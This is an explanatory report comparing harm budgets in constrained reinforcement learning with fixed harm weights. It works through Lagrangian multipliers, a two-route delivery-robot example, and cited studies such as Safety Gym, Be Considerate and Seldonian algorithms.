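# Harm budgets in constrained reinforcement learning as a substitute for a fixed weight on harm

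## From a fixed weight on harm to a harm budget

Constrained reinforcement learning methods train an agent to do a task as well as it can while keeping some measured quantity under a limit. If that quantity is harm to bystanders, the limit is a harm budget. In the main alternative, a fixed weight on harm, the designer picks a number before training, multiplies harm by it, and subtracts the result from the agent's task reward. Both approaches require a measurement of harm, but with a budget the designer sets the limit and training works out the weight.

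Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may be random, for example taking the left fork with probability 2/3. The return is the sum of the rewards in a run. It usually varies by chance, because of the policy or the world, so training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over many runs. Many formulations also multiply each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, equal to or slightly below 1, for every step of delay.

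Anything the designer leaves out of the reward does not affect what the agent learns. In a common example from Amodei and colleagues (2016), a robot breaks a vase because it is in the way on the best path between two points. If the reward covers only the trip, breaking the vase does not lower the reward. Researchers call this kind of damage a negative side effect, and the most direct remedy is to add a weighted term for the missing consideration to the reward.

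### The caring coefficient

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, proposed paying the agent according to the state in which it leaves things for others. Their agent acts alone, finishes, and hands the environment over to people or machines that follow fixed policies of their own. (Their picture is a kitchen that university students share.) The agent need not know who comes next. It has a set of candidate value functions $V$, each with a probability $P(V)$, where $V(s)$ is the return that somebody can expect if they start from a world in state $s$. The agent's reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ is then

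$$
r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s')=\begin{cases}\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal}\\[2pt] \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\, F(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal.}\end{cases}
$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own task reward, a terminal state is one in which its run ends, and $F(s')$ measures how well off others are in the state the agent leaves behind. In the basic version, $F(s')=\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$, the others' expected future return. The caring coefficients are $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. The agent has its original reward and ignores others when $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=0$, and it ignores its own task reward when $\alpha_1=0$. Most of the paper's experiments set $\alpha_1$ to 1, which makes $\alpha_2$ a caring coefficient in the ordinary sense of a fixed weight on others' welfare.

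The idea works in small simulations. In a kitchen where every action carries a penalty of 1 and both coefficients are 1, an agent without the extra term left the fridge open and ruined the ingredients that the next cook needed. With the extra term, it took one more step and closed the door. When the next cook had a peanut allergy, the agent took two more steps to disinfect the room. It also took one step to turn on an oven it didn't need, which saved the next cook two steps.

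Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the effect of increasing the coefficient in Craft-World, a grid environment modelled on the game Minecraft. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of the same work, gives the set-up in more detail. Two agents enter one after the other, and each has to make a box, which requires wood, a hammer and the key to a factory. There is only one key. Each step carries a penalty of 1. The first agent can leave with the key, in which case the second can never finish. It can also haul spare wood to the factory for the second agent, for an extra penalty of 12.

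At $\alpha_2=0$, the first agent walked out with the key. As soon as $\alpha_2$ rose above zero, it dropped the key off on its way to the exit, which reduced its own reward little or not at all and helped the second agent a great deal. At higher values, it also carried materials for the second agent and left the key near the door where that agent would come in. It was then giving up a lot of its own reward for a small benefit to the second agent, and the average reward of the two had fallen. That average was highest at an intermediate value of $\alpha_2$.

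The preprint also contains a version in which both agents act at the same time and cannot carry spare materials. Its numbers are clear enough to show where the jumps come from.

| Caring coefficient $\alpha_2$ (with $\alpha_1=1$) | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

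If the first agent returns the key, it loses 1 point and the second agent gains 90, so it does this once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. If it lets the second agent use the key first, it loses 8 points and the second agent gains 8, so it does this once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1. Each threshold is the first agent's loss divided by the second agent's gain. Raising the coefficient from 0.02 to 0.9 would therefore not change behaviour, but raising it from 0.9 to 1.1 would shift 8 points from the first agent to the second without changing the total.

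So the effect of a coefficient depends on the exchange rates in a particular environment, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance. Another of the 2022 experiments shows this in terms of the people affected. Five future agents need a key to collect packages, and the acting agent decides where to leave it. With $\alpha_2=1$, it chose a room that two of the five could enter. With $\alpha_2=5$, it chose a room open to four, and with $\alpha_2=25$, it walked to the common area, where all five could get the key. A designer who wanted four of the five to have access could not have derived the value 5 from that goal alone, because the coefficient needed also depends on how far apart the rooms are.

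Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues are frank about the difficulty. Different agents may gain rewards on very different scales, they observe, and one might try to correct for this through the coefficients, but "in general it may be difficult to determine appropriate values for them". (They do remark at one point that $\alpha_2$ can serve as a "budget". They mean the loss that the acting agent will bear for the sake of others, which is a different thing from a limit on the harm that others bear.)

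### Harm as a cost of its own

A budget needs something to count. The basic caring reward does not supply it, because it mixes harm with help: the agent that preheats the oven earns credit in the same currency as the agent that refrains from spoiling the food. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues have a second version that separates them, which they label "penalize negative change". It replaces the others' value at the end of the run with the lower of two values, the one at the end and the one at the start:

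$$
F(s')=\sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\big),
$$

where $s_0$ is the initial state. Making others worse off than they were at the start lowers the agent's reward, and making them better off does not raise it. In one of their experiments the acting agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for one of six players. The basic version moved the doll closer to the majority. Under this version the agent left the doll where it had found it, since any move would have put one of the six at a disadvantage.

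A small piece of algebra turns this into a cost. The lower of two numbers equals the second number minus any shortfall of the first below it, so

$$
F(s')=\underbrace{\sum_V P(V)\,V(s_0)}_{\text{the same whatever the agent does}}-\underbrace{\sum_V P(V)\,\max\big(0,\,V(s_0)-V(s')\big)}_{\text{harm cost}}.
$$

The second sum is the expected loss of others' value relative to the starting state. The harm cost equals this loss at the step on which the run ends and zero at every other step. If the next cook could have expected a return of −10 from the kitchen as the agent found it and can expect −14 from the kitchen as the agent left it, the harm cost is 4. If the cook can now expect −6, the harm cost is zero, and the agent gets no credit for the improvement. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use a weighted reward and do not define a separate cost. This report adds one to express their proposal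 and the constrained one in the same terms.

The conversion is exact when there is no discounting ($\gamma=1$), the starting state is fixed and every run ends. With discounting, the first sum would depend on how soon the agent finished, so it would no longer cancel out of the comparison between policies.

The harm cost also inherits two weaknesses. First, if a single $V$ covers several people, a gain to one can offset a loss to another. According to the preprint, the best policy may then do damage and just enough good to make up for it. Giving each bystander a separate $V$ avoids that trade. Second, an agent may never finish, and so never reach the step at which the harm would count. For their basic reward, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy always finishes if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and finishing is possible. The problem does not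 arise for a delivery trip with a fixed end.

### A limit on expected harm

With harm recorded separately, the designer can leave it out of the reward and put a limit on it. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward. A CMDP adds one or more costs and a limit for each. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on its task, $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected harm cost over a stated period such as one trip, and $d$ for the harm budget. The problem is

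$$
\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d .
$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024), which takes the model from Altman (1999), compares seven common ways of writing the constraint and lists the limit on expected cost among the most popular. Part of the appeal is that expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return, so the same learning methods can estimate both. Some of the other forms are much stricter. One requires the total cost of every run to stay under the limit with probability 1, and another applies a limit at every step. The expected-cost form limits only the average, so a particular trip may go well over $d$ as long as enough other trips stay below it.

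In announcing OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for research on safe learning, Achiam, Ray and Amodei explained the change with a self-driving car. The car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine at the beginning. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be profitable despite the fines. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the fine rises during training until the car meets that rate.

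The adjustable fine has a precise counterpart, which comes from a classical device in optimisation. The Lagrangian of the problem is

$$
\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,
$$

and $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, or just the multiplier. To see why this expression enforces the budget, imagine an opponent who chooses $\lambda$ so as to make $\mathcal{L}$ as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can drive $\mathcal{L}$ down without limit by raising $\lambda$. If the policy is under budget, the bracket is negative, the opponent's best choice is $\lambda=0$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is simply the task return. A policy that does as well as possible against this opponent therefore has the highest task return of all the policies that respect the budget, and that was the original problem.

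Training does not solve this game in one go. A primal-dual method alternates between the two players. For the policy's turn, the multiplier stays put. The term $\lambda d$ is then the same for every policy and drops out, and what remains is to maximise $J_R(\pi)-\lambda J_C(\pi)$. As *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) spells out, that is ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward, the task reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. For the multiplier's turn, the algorithm measures the harm that the current policy causes and sets

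$$
\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big).
$$

The dual step size $\eta$ sets how far the multiplier moves for each unit of harm above or below the budget. Harm above the budget raises the multiplier, which is the weight on harm in the next round, and harm below the budget lowers it. The multiplier never goes below zero, because a negative weight would reward the agent for doing damage. When there are several costs, each has its own limit and multiplier. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this setup and applies the same update after each round of policy training. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a learned price of violating the constraint.

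The fixed weight is a special case of this scheme. Set $\eta=0$ and the multiplier never leaves its starting value, so all that remains of the algorithm is the policy's turn. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, who argue for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning generally, make the same observation about their own version of the update. The link to the caring coefficients takes one more line. An agent with coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ on task reward and harm maximises $\alpha_1 J_R(\pi)-\alpha_2 J_C(\pi)$. Dividing by $\alpha_1$, which is positive for any agent with a task to do, changes no comparison between policies and gives

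$$
J_R(\pi)-\frac{\alpha_2}{\alpha_1}\,J_C(\pi),
$$

so the caring agent is a primal-dual learner with $\eta=0$ and $\lambda=\alpha_2/\alpha_1$. In the experiment with the doll, where $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=10$, the multiplier sits at 10 from the first step of training to the last.

### A delivery robot with two routes

The rest of the discussion uses an example small enough to solve by hand. A delivery robot can take either of two routes. The fast route earns a task reward of 10 and causes 4 units of harm, because the robot travels along a crowded pavement where people have to get out of its way. The slow route earns 7 and causes 1 unit. The harm budget is $d=2$ per trip.

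Always taking the fast route breaks the budget, and always taking the slow one leaves some of it unused. The robot can do better by choosing at random, taking the fast route with probability $p$. Its expected harm is then $1+3p$ and its expected reward is $7+3p$. The budget requires $1+3p\le 2$, so $p$ can be at most one third. The best policy therefore takes the fast route one time in three, which causes 2 units of harm and earns a reward of 8 per trip on average.

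Suppose the designer loosened the budget from 2 to 2.1. The robot could take the fast route a little more often and would earn 8.1. Reward rises by one unit for each extra unit of permitted harm. This rate, $(10-7)/(4-1)=1$, is the implied weight on harm, which is the task reward lost for each unit of harm avoided at the budget. Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, does the same calculation for a doctor who chooses diagnostic tests under a spending limit. When the limit falls between two achievable levels of cost, the best plan mixes the two, and the multiplier is the difference in value divided by the difference in cost.

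Economists call this quantity the shadow price, and it equals the multiplier at the optimum. *CLAUSE* (2025), a paper on reasoning over knowledge graphs under limits on computation, states that for CMDPs in general, under standard regularity conditions, the optimal multiplier is the rate at which the best attainable reward rises as the budget loosens. One can check this directly in the robot's case. With a multiplier of $\lambda$, the fast route is worth $10-4\lambda$ and the slow route $7-\lambda$. The fast route is better when $\lambda<1$ and the slow route when $\lambda>1$. At $\lambda=1$ both are worth 6, so a policy that mixes the two is a best response only at that value.

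The price depends on where the budget lies.

| Harm budget $d$ | Share of trips on the fast route | Expected harm | Expected reward | Implied price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/6 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

The harm and reward columns trace the reward-harm frontier, the highest task reward attainable at each level of harm. Between 1 and 4 units of harm, the frontier is a straight line with a slope of 1, so the multiplier is the same in the first three rows. In the last row, the robot takes the fast route every time and still has one unit of permitted harm left, so a larger budget would not increase its reward. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the general rule that a limit that does not bind has a multiplier of zero. A budget below 1 unit has no solution, because even the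 slow route does 1 unit of harm.

A learner that starts at $\lambda=0$ with a dual step size of 0.1 would reach the right multiplier, 1, in five updates. At $\lambda=0$ the fast route is better, so the robot always takes it and causes 4 units of harm, which is 2 over the budget. The multiplier therefore rises by $0.1\times 2=0.2$. The fast route is still better at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the multiplier rises by the same amount each time until it reaches 1. (This assumes that the robot finds the best route for the current multiplier before each update, which real learners only approximate.) The multiplier need not stay at 1. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes harm and multipliers that swung up and down throughout training.

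The one-in-three policy relies on the budget being an average. One trip in three causes 4 units of harm, twice the budget, and the people on the pavement that day get no benefit from the two quiet trips. If the limit of 2 applied to every trip separately, the robot would always have to take the slow route and would earn 7. Bingham shows that the loss from such a per-run limit is at most the difference in value between the two options being mixed. For the robot, that difference is 3 and the actual loss is 1.

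One view is that the designer should decide how much harm is acceptable and let training find the weight. The other is that the designer should decide how much task reward a unit of harm is worth, keep that weight fixed, and accept whatever amount of harm results. Ramirez and colleagues argue firmly for constraints, but only for non-negotiable requirements, and they grant that a penalty may suit a soft preference better. Avoiding harm to bystanders can plausibly be either a non-negotiable requirement or a soft preference. People would not tolerate a robot that knocks them over whenever the task reward is high enough, but a robot that never made anyone step aside could hardly use a pavement.

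The disagreement involves several narrower questions, most of which already arise for the robot. One is whether any fixed weight could have made it take the fast route one time in three. Another is whether "2 units per trip" is easier to defend to the people on the pavement than "one unit of reward per unit of harm", given that the designer still had to choose the 2. The multiplier may also fail to settle, which would matter because the policy would keep changing with it. While the multiplier climbed from 0 to 1, the robot took the fast route every time, at double the permitted harm, and unless it was training in a simulator, those trips exposed real people to that harm. Two routes with known rewards are also much simpler than the problems people actually train agents on, where whether a learned multiplier does any better than a carefully chosen fixed weight is an experimental question.

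## The case for setting a budget

The best-known case for budgets in reinforcement learning comes from *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), the paper that introduced Safety Gym. Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for agents that must avoid harm while they learn. They argue that making a system safe means, in practice, keeping it away from hazards, and that a requirement to stay away from something is already a constraint. A designer who has only a reward must first turn that requirement into a trade-off.

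### Searching for the right weight

Their main objection to the trade-off is that a designer cannot check it in advance. No formula converts a desired level of safety into the penalty that will produce it, so the designer has to train an agent to find out what a penalty does. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing useful. With any weight below 1, the delivery robot takes the fast route every time, at twice the permitted harm. If it could also stay in the depot, for no reward and no harm, any weight above 7 would keep it there, because the slow route earns only 7. A designer who doesn't yet know what the routes earn, or how much harm they cause, can't work out either threshold.

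Ramirez and colleagues add that a weight has no meaning on its own. It is an amount of task reward per unit of harm, so its meaning depends on how large the rewards are. Doubling the robot's rewards, to 20 and 14, would not change the deliveries or the pavement, but under a fixed weight of 1.5 the robot would switch from the slow route to the fast one. Under a budget of 2, it would still take the fast route on one trip in three.

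The scale of the recorded harm matters as well. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) describes an agent that explores as widely as it can while avoiding holes. When the harm recorded for a hole was lowered, the agent needed a larger penalty parameter for similar results. A budget has the same problem, since its number also depends on the units of harm. Anyone who knows that the scale has changed can correct a weight or a budget by simple arithmetic. The main difficulty with a weight is choosing it in the first place, when nobody knows the exchange rate between reward and harm.

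With a single kind of harm, the designer can close in on the right weight without a formula. A higher weight never leads to a best policy that does more harm, so the designer can repeatedly halve the range of possible weights, though each guess requires a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues counted the runs needed to train a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its connections active. A penalty of 0.001 on active connections left 84.5% of them active, and a penalty of 1 left 25.3%. After five more runs, a penalty of 0.221 left 50.5% active, which was within their tolerance of one percentage point. The search took seven runs of about eight minutes each. A learned multiplier can reach the target in a single run, which takes less than 2% longer than a run with a fixed penalty.

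The paper's results weaken the example somewhat. Training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs, so overshooting the target barely reduced it, and the penalty of 1 had already satisfied the limit before the halving began. The search is worth running only where overshooting noticeably hurts performance, as it does for the robot, which earns 8 per trip under the budget but only 7 under any weight between 1 and 7.

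In the other tuning experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, a simple classifier sorts 400 points into two equally large classes, but the average probability it gives to one class must be at least 70%. Meeting that limit lowers accuracy from 99.75% to about 84%. They tried 20 values, zero and 19 others from 0.0001 to 100, each as a fixed penalty and then as a dual step size.

| | Fixed penalty | Learned multiplier |
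|---|---|---|
| What the 20 numbers set | the weight itself | the dual step size |
| Settings that landed within one point of 70% | 0 | 15 |
| Closest result to the target | 75% | 70% |
| Accuracy at that result | 74% | 84% |

Penalties up to 1 left the average probability between 50% and 54%, and the next penalty tried, 2.15, raised it to 75%. Only the five smallest step sizes missed, because the multiplier changed too slowly to reach the required value before training ended.

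A score of 15 to 0 flatters the multiplier. It settled at 1.83, which falls in the gap between 1 and 2.15, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer sweep may well find a penalty that works. The ten points of accuracy also reflect the coarseness of the grid, since the closest penalty overshot the target by five points. What remains is still a good argument. The step size affects how quickly training reaches the answer, so a wide range of values will do, whereas the weight determines what the answer is. (They also give an example in which no fixed penalty gives the right answer.)

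Neither experiment involves an agent that acts in a world, or harm to anybody. They are relevant to harm budgets only if harm responds as abruptly to changes in its weight. It did in Craft-World, where most changes in the caring coefficient had no effect and a few changed behaviour abruptly.

### Several limits at once

A real delivery robot might have to limit near misses, noise and blocked doorways, each with its own weight. Finding suitable weights then gets much harder, as Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) showed in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated character like those in video games. The character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time.

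The first experiments used fixed weights. Each rule's weight took one of seven values, from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times that scale, and one agent was trained for every combination. With the marker rule alone, all seven agents obeyed it and many of them also did well at the task. With the lava rule added, 2 of 49 agents obeyed both rules and did well at the task, and with all three rules, none of the 343 agents did.

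Roy and colleagues then replaced the weights with limits. At each step, a cost equals 1 if the character is doing the unwanted thing and 0 if it isn't, so the average cost is the share of time the character spends doing it. "Out of lava 99% of the time" translates directly into a limit of 0.01. They chose this form because limits on other kinds of cost can be hard to set by intuition. In earlier work they cite, researchers first had to train an agent without limits to learn the normal range of costs. A budget of "2 units of harm" is also hard to set unless the units mean something to whoever sets it.

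When Roy and colleagues imposed the limits one at a time, the agent learned the task and obeyed each limit. When they imposed five at once, including added limits on speed and leaving the ground, it obeyed all five but failed at the task entirely. It had found trivial behaviour that broke no limits, and it could not improve at the task without breaking some. They then added a sixth limit requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of attempts. The agent satisfied all six, and it learned faster when the multiplier on the sixth limit could also increase the weight on the ordinary task reward. The method later worked with four of the behavioural limits in a much larger game world.

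The limits also needed some engineering, and the comparison with fixed weights is not exact, because the agents in the grid searches trained for 3 million steps and the agents with five limits trained for 10 million. A full grid is also one of the least efficient ways to search for good weights, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expertise or a better search would help. The result still favors limits, because all 343 attempts with fixed weights failed and the designer could have specified three percentages instead.

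Limits can also fail in a way that weights do not, because a limit may be impossible to meet. Roy and colleagues gave one agent the impossible requirement of never touching the ground. The multiplier kept growing until learning collapsed, and they had to rescale the weights to keep them bounded. If the delivery robot had only its two routes and a budget of 0.5, it would still be half a unit over budget on the slow route, and with a dual step size of 0.1 its multiplier would rise by 0.05 at every update without end. Ramirez and colleagues see some use in this endless growth, because it often means that no policy can meet the limit. With a fixed weight of 1.5, the robot would take the slow route and the designer would get no such warning.

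### Harm during training, and new tasks

Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed weight doesn't limit the harm an agent does during training, even if the finished agent avoids hazards. That is true, but a learned multiplier doesn't automatically do better. The delivery robot went over its budget on every trip while its multiplier climbed, whereas a fixed weight of 1.5 would have given it a reason to prefer the slow route from the first trip. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), on teaching robots to walk under constraints, gives this delay in adjusting the weights as one possible reason primal-dual learners break their limits during training.

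Ray and colleagues are careful on this point. They write that constraints solve the problem if the agent also satisfies them while it explores, and that a CMDP does not by itself provide a way to achieve that. The objection therefore favours algorithms that keep an agent within its limit from the start. It gives no reason to prefer a slowly rising multiplier to a well-chosen weight. (Their own experiments in Safety Gym compare constrained learners only with agents that ignore harm, so they don't settle the matter either.)

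Ray and colleagues conjecture that separating the task reward from the safety requirements will make those requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks. A reward for assembling one product may be of little use for assembling another, but a cost for "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the agent is building.

The conjecture supports recording harm separately, but a designer can do that and still multiply harm by a fixed weight. The case for a budget also needs the claim that the limit transfers better than the weight. Suppose the robot moves on to hot food, and the fast route now earns 16 while everything else stays the same. The weight at which the two routes score equally rises from 1 to $(16-7)/(4-1)=3$. With a weight of 1.5, the robot used to keep to the slow route, but now it takes the crowded pavement every time. With a budget of 2, the people there are exactly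 as well off as before. A budget therefore suits a designer who wants to guarantee them a fixed level of protection, though whether that level should stay the same when the delivery matters more is a separate question.

### A limit that others can check

Ramirez and colleagues call accountability the more fundamental argument for a budget. Suppose a team that wants faster deliveries lowers the robot's weight on harm from 1.5 to 0.9. In the project's records this looks like ordinary tuning, but it raises harm from 1 unit per trip to 4. To get the same result under a budget, the team would have to raise the permitted harm to 4, and anyone reading the specification could see the change. A stated limit is also a claim about the trained agent that outsiders can test and dispute.

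Constrained training cannot begin until somebody has written down a limit on harm, whereas training with a fixed weight can. A team using a fixed weight could still publish a target for harm and report its results against it, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that one can measure harm under either method. The advantage of a budget is therefore modest but probably real, since people under pressure tend to skip optional steps.

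A budget figure on its own may also mislead, because it limits only the average harm and the training method may not enforce even that limit. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a case study of heating and cooling control, the learned weight (the multiplier) has a ceiling. Once the weight reaches that ceiling, the method behaves like a fixed penalty, however far the system is over the limit.

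Even a limit set honestly may apply to the wrong quantity. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* puts firm bounds on the insulin dose and on how fast it can change. The paper notes that these bounds guarantee an allowed dose but not a safe blood glucose level. Likewise, the delivery team could keep its budget at 2 and quietly stop counting near misses.

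Ray and colleagues address a broader form of this worry, which is that constraints only move the difficulty from designing rewards to designing costs. They answer that the methods for learning rewards from human judgements can learn costs too. That is a fair answer, but the same methods help a designer who uses a fixed weight just as much.

### Limits with a stated probability

Everything so far takes for granted that the trained agent's true harm is known. In practice a designer estimates it from limited data, and an agent that looks safe in the sample may not be. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built this uncertainty into the requirement. The user chooses a measure $g$ that is above zero when behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability of failure $\delta$. If $D$ is the training data and $a(D)$ is the model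 or policy that algorithm $a$ produces from it, the algorithm must satisfy

$$
\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta .
$$

With $\delta=0.05$, at most about one training set in twenty should lead to an unacceptable result. This doesn't mean that one trip in twenty may go wrong. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. In their versions, the algorithm splits the data in two, uses one part to pick a promising candidate and tests it on the other. If the test doesn't give enough confidence, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

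Thomas and colleagues also hold that a user can choose a tolerance more easily than a weight, and they illustrate this with simulated job applicants. Ordinary regression on 1,000 applicants overrated one group relative to the other by 0.67 on average, on a scale where aptitudes mostly ran from −3 to 3. A user can say that this gap should be at most 0.1. The penalty weight that achieves this was about 4.9, but they found it by repeating the whole exercise on large amounts of simulated data, whereas a real user would have one data set.

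They also tested the idea by predicting the university grades of 43,303 students in Brazil from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 of each other, with a probability of about 95%.

The insulin experiment is closest to a harm budget. The algorithm could adjust the mealtime doses of a simulated patient with diabetes, as long as low blood sugar did not become more common than under the existing treatment. In 200 trials, it never returned a policy that broke this rule, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm, whose reward penalized low blood sugar, often returned policies that made it more common.

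This is good evidence for testing a policy before using it, but weaker evidence for preferring limits to weights. The Seldonian algorithm keeps the old treatment until a safety test gives enough confidence in a new one, while the standard algorithm returns the policy with the best predicted performance. A designer could apply the same safety test to a policy trained under a fixed weight. The primal-dual update includes no such test, so adopting a harm budget does not by itself provide this guarantee.

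### Whether harm to bystanders has a threshold

Thomas and colleagues intend their method for cases in which one requirement matters more than the rest, and they recommend trade-off methods for other cases. In the insulin example, they would limit low blood sugar and trade off the total amount of insulin, whose long-term effects are less serious. Ramirez and colleagues similarly say that a penalty is often more natural when no clear threshold exists. Ray and colleagues say that safety requirements generally do have a threshold, because beyond some point reducing harm further no longer makes the system usefully safer.

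The benefit of reducing a hazard can plausibly level off. A robot that already passes people at a distance of three metres gains little from passing at four. The benefit of reducing harm itself rarely levels off. If the robot causes 1 unit of harm per trip instead of 2, fewer people have to jump aside, and the improvement is as real as the one from 3 to 2. But a budget of 2 gives the learner no reward for that improvement. If the fast route earned 7.01 instead of 10, the robot would still take it one trip in three, causing an extra unit of harm per trip on average for a gain of about 0.003 in reward.

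Medicine has clear thresholds for what counts as some harms, but setting a budget also requires deciding how often those harms may happen. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* uses the standard definition of low blood sugar, below 70 milligrams per decilitre, but sets no limit on how often it may occur. Instead, the designers gave a penalty of 1 for low readings and a reward of 0.2 for good ones, and kept these numbers small partly to make training more stable.

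Thomas and colleagues based their limit on the patient's existing treatment, and the robot's budget could be set in the same way. If human couriers on the same streets cause 2 units of harm per trip, a budget of 2 requires the robot to do no worse, which people on the pavement could understand and might insist on. This approach works best for injuries, where most people would regard "no more than now" as the least they could ask. For the minor nuisance of stepping aside, it is hard to see why 2 units should be acceptable but not 2.1, and a penalty would suit that kind of harm better by the test that Ramirez and colleagues propose.

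## The case for keeping a fixed weight

The simplest reason to prefer a fixed weight is that an agent under a budget gains nothing by reducing harm that is already within the limit. Two other reasons come from economics. Separate budgets give the same harm different weights in different places, and a fixed weight sometimes works better than a cap when the designer doesn't know how much reward the agent must give up to avoid harm.

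### Free harm below the limit

At the best policy $\pi^*$ for a CMDP and its multiplier $\lambda^*$,

$$
\lambda^*\,\big(J_C(\pi^*)-d\big)=0 .
$$

This condition is called complementary slackness, and *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states it as a lemma for CMDPs. It requires the product of the multiplier and the unused budget to be zero, so either the agent uses up its budget exactly or the multiplier is zero. When the multiplier is zero, the agent maximises its task reward with no penalty for harm.

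Suppose the delivery company sends the robot to a second site. The fast route there again earns 10 and causes 4 units of harm, but the slow route earns 9.7 and causes 1. With a budget of 5 per trip, the robot takes the fast route every time, because 4 units are within the limit and 10 is more than 9.7. The slow route would spare the people on the pavement 3 units of harm and reduce the reward by 0.3, or 0.1 per unit of harm avoided. With any fixed weight above 0.1, the robot would take the slow route.

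Starting with a higher multiplier doesn't keep the robot on the slow route. If the multiplier begins at 1, the robot takes the slow route and causes 4 units less harm than the budget allows. With a dual step size of 0.1, each update then lowers the multiplier by 0.4 until it reaches zero on the third, and the robot switches to the fast route. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same kind of rule. Ramirez and colleagues count the falling multiplier as a benefit because it lets training concentrate on the task, but it is a benefit only if further reductions in harm have no value.

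If the designer lowered the budget from 5 to 2, the robot at the second site would still take the fast route one trip in three, earning 9.8 instead of 9.7 by doing twice the harm. A budget of 1 would stop this, but the designer can't know that it gives up little reward at this site without knowing what the routes earn, and not knowing that was the main difficulty with choosing a weight. At the first site, tightening the budget from 2 to 1 reduces reward by a full unit per trip. The designer could also lower the budget a little at a time and retrain, but a budget was supposed to avoid this kind of search.

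Agents can probably often avoid harm by giving up only a little reward. In an experiment by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the shortest path to an exit ran through a garden whose owner lost 20 points whenever somebody walked through it. An agent with a caring coefficient of zero for the owner walked through the garden, while one with a coefficient of 1 went around, losing 1 point for each extra step. A budget that allowed one crossing per trip would have given the agent no reason to make the detour. The experiment also shows that a weight can be set too high. At a coefficient of 10, the agent gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer path as well.

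Some newer multipliers can act inside the budget. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recompute the multiplier from each batch of runs, and it is positive whenever

$$
c+m>d,
$$

where $c$ is the current average harm and $m$ is a second average that gives more weight to runs with higher task reward. At the second site, a robot that always takes the fast route has $c=m=4$. The sum is 8, which exceeds the budget of 5, so the robot faces a penalty even though it is within the limit. On the slow route the sum is only 2, and the penalty disappears again. Yu and colleagues designed the method to make the multiplier respond smoothly to changes in the policy. It can discourage some harm below the limit, but it doesn't put a lasting price on all of it.

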